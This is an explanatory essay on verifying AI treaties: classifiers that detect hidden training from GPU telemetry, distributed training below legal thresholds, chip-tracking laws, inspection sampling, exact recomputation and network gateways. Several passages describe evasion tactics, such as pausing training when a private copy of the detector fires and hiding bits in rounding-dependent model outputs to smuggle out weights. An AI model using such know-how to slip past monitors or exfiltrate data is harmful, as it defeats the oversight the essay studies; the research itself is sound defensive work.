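A treaty might restrict training while allowing inference, so an inspector would need to tell the two apart without reading the owner's data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the inspector uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Polling them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip. Another method, which takes more detailed readings, adds at least 1,200% to the running time.

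Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre processors. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs. They then built a classifier from 400 decision trees that vote on whether a recording shows training.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of the others. Even a false-alarm rate that low can be a problem if training is rare. If an inspectorate watched 10,000 chips and 100 of them were training, it would catch 99 at these rates but also flag about 300 others, so three alarms out of four would be false. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a user can adjust the alarm threshold, but fewer false alarms would mean more missed training.

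The study was mainly about disguises. In five rounds, the researchers invented ways to hide training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. They throttled the chip's clock, imitated mining, and mixed a little training into a lot of inference. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier. The classifier examined windows of five seconds or more, so one trick was to split four seconds of training across two windows so that it filled less than half of each. Another was to run a private copy of the classifier and pause training whenever the copy started to detect it. These tactics escaped the previous classifier up to 94% of the time.

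The classifier always caught tricks it had trained on. In a harder test, which left one family of tricks out of the training data, it detected between 43% and 87% of the last round's tricks. The worst result was for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. Training spread across up to eight GPUs was much harder to hide because of the traffic between the chips, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This result matters more for a treaty, since nobody trains a frontier model on one GPU, but eight GPUs are far fewer than the 16,384 that Meta used.

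Rahman and Tajdari expect the defender to keep the advantage because an evader cannot train a model without using energy. To learn from a piece of text, a model has to process it and then work backwards to adjust its parameters, which takes about three times as much computation as processing alone. An evader can only spread out the energy this uses or train less. Hiding a large run by diluting it would mean paying for a great deal of unnecessary inference.

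All of this assumes that the readings are true, but an owner who controls the software could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require tamper-resistant counters, signed transmission that prevents anyone from replaying old readings, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. They say their result moves the difficulty from machine learning to hardware security, where the next question is "Can we build the matching HEM [hardware-enabled mechanism]?"

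An instrument outside the chip could avoid part of this difficulty. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), a probe measures the power draw of a single H200, a successor to the H100, ten million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models the detector had not been trained on. They also tried four ways to disguise training as inference. A hardened detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, each time without having been trained on that strategy. The owner could still tamper with the probe, but an inspector can supply and seal it, whereas the chip's counters are part of hardware the owner controls.

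*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) criticises the short recordings in both studies. A real inspector might watch a GPU for hours, and a single evasion could begin and end within a long stretch of permitted work. It therefore uses 23.4 hours of recordings from 62 runs, some of which alternate training with inference or run both at once. These longer recordings are more realistic, but the AI workloads are less realistic in scale because they all use one small model design with 168 million parameters.

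### Training spread across many small sites

A developer could also avoid inspection by keeping each of its data centres too small to require registration. Rahman simulates this strategy, assuming that a government requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement. In the simulation, the developer stays below that limit at every site and connects the sites over the internet.

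Chips in one data centre normally exchange results constantly over fast links. The DiLoCo family of methods needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then sends a compressed summary of its changes, and the sites average these summaries. Rahman assumes that sites connect at 100 megabits per second (thousands of times slower than data-centre links) with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and that a training run lasts at most about two years. The table gives the cheapest configurations that reach three thresholds.

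| Training threshold | Source of the threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for the same quality in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's proposed agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column qualifies the headline result. Rahman estimates that at 10²⁶ FLOP, the sites lose about 61% of their computing effort because their copies of the model drift apart and their messages lose detail. The 10²⁶ figure already allows for this loss, but limited memory also forces the developer to train too small a model for too long, which wastes most of the remaining compute. A well-planned run in a single data centre could match the result with about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what the research group Epoch AI estimates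 for GPT-4, released in 2023.

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The cost of exceeding a legal threshold supports the narrower conclusion that a FLOP threshold would not stop a rich and determined evader. At the top of the range, the evader's model would be much weaker than its total FLOP suggests. Rahman considers the quality measure too harsh on moderately overtrained models, but this model has an overtraining ratio of 51.

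The largest estimates are also extrapolations. The biggest published run with these methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about two hundred times less than the runs in those estimates. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to as many as 250 times that number. In the simulation, the evader also has more good training text than developers have so far gathered from the open web. The estimates for the cheaper runs, at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, are closer to what people have actually done.

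Rahman rates six countermeasures against private groups and against states:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
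| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The memory limit closes a loophole that Rahman found in MIRI's own proposal. Fifty older A100 chips have about the same computing power as 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory rather than 1,280, so they can hold a much larger model. Limiting memory as well as computing power would make an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP model cost about 50% more and need roughly five times as many sites to reach the same quality. The extra sites would require more staff, who might report the operation.

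Some critics think governing AI through chips is hopeless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 taxonomy, attributes the strongest sceptical position to Mueller, who holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control of all such computing. Rahman's figures partly support Mueller, since traffic monitoring fails and small illicit runs are cheap. But for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, an evader has to buy about 75,000 chips and install them at thousands of addresses without anyone disclosing the plan, and ordinary investigators are good at finding purchases of that size.

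### Objections from chipmakers and critics

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, argued in March 2026 that mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, said that Nvidia representatives had privately reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

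Trade associations also want the technology validated at global scale before any law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. To resolve this, CSET suggests letting companies choose their own method during a testing period, after which the Commerce Department would decide whether to require a particular one.

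Nvidia's August 2025 post "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and hostile states. This is a serious objection to licensing, since anyone who stole the authority's signing key or blocked renewals could shut down hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. The objection is weaker against a location check, which gives nobody the power to turn a chip off. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described Foster's original plan as doing both, tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

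Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. More accurate timing cannot distinguish these cases. Regulators would need customer checks or rules on remote access, and a location system might distract them from both.

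The main civil-liberties worry is surveillance, which Reuel and colleagues raised in their list of open problems. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their classifier never reads a model's parameters, training data or code. That protects the content, but physical readings can still reveal details of the model. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Readings taken once a second reveal far less than such a probe, so a privacy rule would have to limit both what inspectors may read and how finely they may measure.

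Honest customers also bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told CRN that new export rules added another layer of compliance for properly vetted customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". Rudometkin would still accept Nvidia's tracking software if it helped those customers get approval, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

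### The law in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The same month, Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties had introduced a version there. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the early text would have required high-performance chips to have security mechanisms before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

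The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. Its definition of a chip security mechanism, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes "periodic on-site audits" at the customer's approved site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to require it. The department could satisfy the law with inspectors and paperwork, without using any of the technical mechanisms described above. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice because owners can move chips before an inspection they expect.

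In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. Support for the restrictions grew in November after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) reported House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that a consensus on limiting exports was growing.

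On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, but it gave no start date. Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The software estimates location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. Smugglers will not install the software, so investigators will have to look for chips that Nvidia sold but that never appear in the monitoring data.

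Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Besides the Chip Security Act, the package would include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. At a Senate hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. As of December 5, the three bills had not become law.

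### Borrowed methods and a standard of their own

Nearly every component of these mechanisms came from an older field. Signing keys, tamper-resistant enclosures and side-channel analysis (inferring what a chip is doing from its power use and other physical traces) came from hardware security. Licences, approved destinations and customer visits came from export control. Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, and "structuring", the term for splitting a training run to stay below a threshold, comes from money-laundering law. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* adds that the chip industry already had mature ways to trace its products and even restrict where they run.

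The expertise is often borrowed too, as it would be in a rotating exchange. An unsigned memo on timing checks, which shares the title *Location Verification for AI Chips* with the IAPS report, draws on interviews with seven professors from universities including Cornell, Tel Aviv and Carnegie Mellon. The professors did not write the memo, and it disclaims any endorsement by them.

Location verification does not yet have much of its own standard for judging systems. CSET's four criteria make it possible to compare a network message with an inspector's visit, a comparison that neither a cryptographer nor a customs officer would ordinarily need to make. But CSET ultimately judges the system by whether it would produce useful leads at an acceptable price, which is how an export-control official would judge any new tool.

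Workload detection has come closer. Both 2026 studies of disguised training test their detectors on evasion strategies that the detectors were not trained on. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back test data, but here the researchers hold back whole strategies, because an inspector will face an opponent who invents new ones. The newest study also criticizes earlier studies for using recordings too short for an inspector's work. Someone interested only in classification accuracy would have had little reason to make that criticism, and the researchers responded to it by collecting different data.

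There is no agreement on how good a detector needs to be. Rahman and Tajdari leave the alarm threshold to whoever runs the monitor. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms inspectors can investigate and how much hidden training could be missed without undermining a treaty. A detector that is right 98% of the time is good by machine learning standards, but no one has yet worked out whether it would be good enough for a treaty.

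## Verifying what a data centre has computed

A workload classifier might show an inspector that some chips are training a model, but not which model or what data they are using. Suppose a company says that it trained one model within a legal limit and used its other chips only to answer customers' questions. An inspector who doubts this can't rely on the company's records or computers, because the company controls both. The company will not give its models, data and code to an inspector who may work for a rival state.

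Researchers call the owner the prover and the inspector the verifier, terms that come from cryptography. They usually assume that the owner is a "covert adversary", an idea that the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell published in 2010. A covert adversary will cheat, but only if they can still appear honest. This assumption makes the problem much easier, because the inspector can check just a small random sample of the work, as long as cheating runs a high risk of discovery.

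### Snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this idea to AI training. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind published in 2022.) The scheme is based on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian programmes are not making weapons. Likewise, the same chips can train harmless or dangerous models, and an observer outside the data centre cannot tell which.

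The scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same string. Someone who hands over a hash today can therefore prove later which data they had, without revealing the data now. The scheme works as follows:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each advanced AI chip, starting at the few factories that make them.
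2. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The firmware records a hash of this snapshot, and the owner stores the snapshot itself.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model from various stages of training. The inspector receives only hashes of the transcript.
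4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register and examine them, either on site or at a neutral location. They confirm the serial number, read the recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The owner says which transcript produced each snapshot. On a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, they re-run a few segments of the training. Each segment starts from one checkpoint and should arrive very close to the next.
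6. Programs on the trusted cluster check the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on compute or a ban on certain data. The inspector learns the verdict but never sees the data.

A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so a false transcript is very unlikely to produce the same ones by accident, but an owner might deliberately construct one that does. Step 5 adapts "Proof-of-Learning", which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. Shavit's version has to withstand a more capable opponent, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than the training itself cost.

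An owner could simply claim that the snapshot shows a model's random starting values, before any training. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed. Owners could also commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. That is harder in reinforcement learning, where some of the training data is generated only during the run. Shavit left a provably secure method to later researchers and presented the whole scheme as a set of open problems.

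### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden training run. If an inspector checks *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is:

*P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1% of the chips were used to break the rule and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As long as the share is 1%, 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for a hundred thousand.

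The formula assumes that the register is complete, since inspectors cannot select a chip they don't know about. It also assumes that the owner cannot predict or influence the choice, and that every chip used in the violation carries evidence the inspector will recognise. Shavit's chips would not quite meet the last condition. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of the chips that worked for a month would have none. This would only reduce the chance of detection from 95% to 94%. An undetectable false transcript would reduce it much more, because the inspector could then examine every chip used in the violation and find nothing wrong.

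The fraction *f* also shrinks as the world's stock of chips grows. A run that uses 1,000 chips involves 1% of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.01% of a stock of ten million, where the inspector would need about 30,000 checks for the same 95% chance of catching it. Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

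This makes the inspections seem affordable, but the estimate leaves out the trusted clusters and the storage for checkpoints, which may take up terabytes each. The guarantee also applies only to runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation.

### Rounding errors as a hiding place

When an inspector re-runs a calculation on AI chips, the answer often differs slightly from the original. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first sum rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

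A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even on a setting that always picks the likeliest next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company in 2025, found that the main cause was the way servers batch requests. Servers process several users' requests together, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. A common earlier explanation was that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. The lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

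An inspector who re-runs this request has to accept either answer, because rounding could have produced either one. The owner could exploit this by choosing "Queens" to send a 0 and "New York City" to send a 1. Hiding a message in ordinary data is called steganography. With the checking method from Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 study of the problem, the owner can hide only about 0.1 bits per token.

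That is very little per token, but a large data centre produces many tokens. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. At 0.1 bits per token, the owner could send 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the owner controls all the outputs.

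### Exact recomputation

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), which won the best-paper award at the 2026 workshop, presents a way to remove this slack for inference. The outputs vary, but mostly not at random. Inspectors who know exactly how the owner arranged the calculation can arrange it the same way and get the same digits.

Cankaya ran open models on rented Nvidia GPUs using two standard programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, both unmodified. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same type of GPU, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips. Two A100s at different cloud companies also gave identical results. The number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their content did not.

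The exceptions were some models whose developers had compressed the parameters to integers. For these, the software sometimes used "atomic" additions, in which each processor adds its part whenever it finishes, so the order is unpredictable. With one model, Qwen3-8B, the variation disappeared when Cankaya used a different routine for the same step.

Inspectors may not trust the owner's GPUs, or may not have the same ones. Cankaya therefore wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of a GPU. This meant reproducing some odd details, such as the way Nvidia's chips approximate exponentials. To do that, Cankaya recorded a chip's output for every possible 32-bit input, which made a four-gigabyte table.

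The test model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Like other language models, it consists mainly of alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. The emulator matched every intermediate value in the feed-forward block on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In a test with 4,000 tokens, it also matched all 71 million values in the more complicated attention block.

For an inspector to check a calculation by repeating it, the data centre's owner has to record the type of GPU, the exact model, the software, how the model is divided among chips, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes constantly, and it is a single whole number. The owner also stores a hash of one result from late in each calculation. Almost any earlier change would alter that result, so the inspector can recompute the hash and pass or fail the record depending on whether the two hashes match.

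The rounding errors then become useful evidence, because an owner who slips secret requests into a batch and reports a smaller batch size should get digits that don't match the report. But in Cankaya's own experiments, batch size made no difference to the digits when a model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. The average prompt in the usage data that Cankaya cites has about 5,400 tokens, so much secret work at this stage might leave no trace. Batch size has a clearer effect while the model is writing its answer, especially in long texts.

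The amount of computation needed for checking depends on the same sampling formula as in Shavit's scheme. If 0.1% of an owner's records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya estimates that a few server processors could do the basic arithmetic for this each day, and that emulation would need at least ten times as many. But this estimate takes the 3,200 requests from only 50 batches of 64. An owner who hides an extra request falsifies the record of a whole batch, and if 0.1% of batches are false, checking 50 of them finds one only about 5% of the time. Inspectors could fix this with little extra computation by checking one request from each of 3,200 batches. The content of the other requests in a batch doesn't affect the result, so the emulator should not need to recompute them.

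The larger limitation is that the method covers inference, whereas Shavit's scheme is about training. Software for the backward step of training, which adjusts the parameters, often uses atomic additions, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses alternatives. Cankaya tested only Nvidia hardware, and the emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most frontier models are of this kind. Cankaya found that several such models gave identical results in repeated runs, which suggests that they can be emulated too.

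Cryptographers have another way to check a calculation without seeing its inputs. In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner produces a mathematical proof that the answer is correct, which the inspector can verify without learning anything else. In 2023 Shavit judged such proofs far too inefficient for verifying the training of frontier models. They have since become much faster, according to Cankaya, who cites a 2024 system for language models called zkLLM. But a proof only works for a calculation with one definite answer, so this method, too, requires the owner to remove unpredictable rounding.

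### Recording everything that enters or leaves

Recomputation can confirm a declared calculation, but not that the owner declared everything. Cankaya and four co-authors therefore propose monitoring the network cables, because the results of any secret work would have to leave the building to be of much use, and would usually leave through the network.

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a gateway device on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes to the inspector, while the owner stores the original traffic. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching data in a secure facility. Computers there re-run the work and check that it was permitted. The owner cannot invent a harmless record afterwards, because its hash would not match the one the inspector holds.

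The device also has to stop messages hidden in the traffic's headers and timing. Each packet of data has a header containing some arbitrary numbers, which an owner could use as a code, so the device overwrites them with random ones. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between them could carry a message too.

Neither side would trust a device that the other had built. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique can rule out sabotage of a chip by a highly capable adversary. In the proposed design, each side supplies some of the processors and checks what the other side's processors are doing. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any computing, give each side a copy of the relevant signals. To produce random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and they then combine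 the two so that neither can control the result.

Some leaks would remain. For example, the owner could fake a hardware failure and choose when an answer breaks off, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate could carry about 1,000 bits a day. The hidden messages in model outputs are a far larger problem because they could carry 40 million bits a second. Exact recomputation is one way to deal with them.

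Nobody has yet tested the complete device. A simulation in Python handled 39 million bits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre may carry 100 billion. Other companies' systems already process traffic at high speeds, however. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They also assume that someone is guarding the building, because an owner could otherwise send data by radio or through the power lines. Even a perfect gateway would not stop secret work inside the data centre, and some valuable results are very short, such as a yes-or-no answer to a military question, which needs only one bit.

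Two companies have begun to build parts of such systems. The hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and uses DiFR, a statistical check that tolerates rounding differences. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both companies stand to gain from demand for verification, which makes the red team's independence valuable. Some of that demand now comes from employees of AI companies, 1,171 of whom asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

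### Limits on research

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers limits on algorithm research, which would be much harder to verify than limits on large training runs. An earlier study by Peter Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. MIRI's proposed agreement would require owners to register only clusters with the computing power of 16 H100s or more.

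Scher's 28 mechanisms go well beyond computing. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that are known to do advanced AI work, and five for checking what registered chips are doing. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading, which Scher admits is not verification in the usual sense.

Most of the mechanisms have precedents elsewhere. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so. A legal precedent therefore does not always show that a mechanism works in practice.

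One of the more promising ideas is to detect secret projects by inspecting large data centres. A hidden laboratory could invent a better training method on a few chips, but would then want many more chips to exploit it. If inspectors review the code for all large training runs, perhaps with AI tools that report only violations, they could notice an undeclared method. This would not help if the laboratory had enough hidden chips of its own, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The problem gets worse as AI systems learn to do research, because a secret project would then need chips but few human experts who might reveal it.

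Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start soon, while most methods for checking chips need more research. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is serious because employee monitoring, sting operations and reviews before publication would affect thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

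### Two plans for an international agreement

In July 2025 two groups published plans for combining such methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's task into four questions. Did the declared calculations happen as the owner says? Do the models, data and code have the required properties? Has the owner accounted for all use of known data centres? Are there any hidden data centres?

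Baker and colleagues then propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors for measurements such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself. The benefit of using several depends on how independent they are. If three layers each missed one violation in five, all three would miss fewer than one in a hundred, but only if they failed for unrelated reasons. They call their layers "largely independent", but the plans for network taps and sensors both rely on trusted clusters to analyse the data, so a flaw in those clusters could defeat both.

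In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues start from the agreements governments might make. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. They expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain very difficult to verify, because armies do not want inspectors examining their equipment.

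For data centres, Harack and colleagues describe two approaches. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that protects data during a calculation and can attest to which program ran. The other uses network devices that produce hashes, much like the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed a year later. Both depend on a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where the inspector's secret tests can be run on the owner's secret models without either side seeing the other's secrets.

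| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of computing | Thousands of chips over several months | Small data centres as well as large ones |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Could each form a full layer | Useful support, but less suitable as the main basis of an agreement |
| New security features in chips | Could eventually leave the least room for error | Slow to introduce and hard for rivals to trust |
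| Devices outside the chip | Could work with existing chips, but need more research | Could perhaps be ready after several months of focused work |

Much of the disagreement comes from their assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately make several worst-case assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many sites with almost no loss of efficiency. Rahman later simulated this and found a large loss at the biggest scales, so the assumption may be too pessimistic. But Harack and colleagues' timetable for devices outside the chip seems optimistic, since the gateway was still only a design in mid-2026. Both groups agree that none of the technical methods is ready for a treaty, and that work on them has to start before governments need them.

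### Borrowed tools for an unusual purpose

Verification comes closer than chip tracking to being a field whose researchers build on one another's work. Shavit had no reliable way to tell training from other computing, and the later workload classifiers address that problem. Cankaya and colleagues say they chose their problem from the framework in Baker's report, and they reproduce its diagram. They then identify hidden messages in outputs as the main remaining leak, which exact recomputation could close. The survey *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), whose title echoes that of Shavit's paper, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* both cite that paper and a 2024 report on verification by Scher and Lisa Thiergart.

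Here the researchers say where their problem came from, evidence that was missing for the 2024 list of open problems. The group of researchers is still small. Cankaya wrote or co-wrote both of the 2026 papers on recomputation and traffic, and Miles Brundage is an author of both 2025 plans. Members of the group tend to call their subject "AI verification", so if a new discipline is forming, it may be narrower than technical AI governance.

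Most of the components come from older fields. The idea of an inspector who distrusts the inspected party comes from nuclear arms control, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the agency's methods one by one to see which could apply to AI. Hashes, zero-knowledge proofs and the concept of the covert adversary come from cryptography. The cryptographer Dan Boneh also co-wrote one of the contributions to ICML's 2025 workshop, according to its programme.

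Machine-learning engineers have also been working on the rounding problem, for reasons other than verification. Thinking Machines Lab wanted reproducible experiments and more stable reinforcement learning, which suffers when the software for training and inference rounds differently. It wrote routines that do not depend on batch size, and with them all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test, an improved version of the routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 without them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the developers of SGLang, another inference program, built on this work for similar reasons. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* treats the variation as a threat to benchmark scores.

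People who need to check untrusted computers for reasons unrelated to AI treaties have met the same difficulty. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) deals with document search, where a publisher supplies texts along with lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A user has to recompute the numbers to check that they match the texts, and small differences between machines make the comparison harder. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a market in which strangers rent out their GPUs for inference. It cites existing systems that discourage cheating with repeated calculations, random samples, deposits and cryptographic proofs.

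These groups have somewhat different requirements, however. In the GPU market, verification only has to make cheating lose money on average, and a worker's unpaid earnings can serve as the deposit. A treaty inspector cannot accept even occasional cheating, because a single secret training run might be the one that matters.

Inspectors and machine learning engineers differ more sharply over batch size. Engineers want software that gives the same answer whatever the batch size, but an inspector then can't tell from the digits whether the owner secretly added requests to a batch. Cankaya therefore suggests that a treaty could oblige owners to use software whose results do depend on batch size, which engineers at Thinking Machines Lab would consider a defect. So far this is one researcher's suggestion, and DeepSeek has already made the answers of its V4 models independent of batch size.

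## Measuring AI systems for policy decisions

An inspector who has confirmed every calculation in a data centre still does not know what the resulting model can do. Someone has to test the model, and a company or government then has to decide whether the results are good enough to release it.

### From a feared harm to a release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worries that someone could use them to develop a biological or chemical weapon. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

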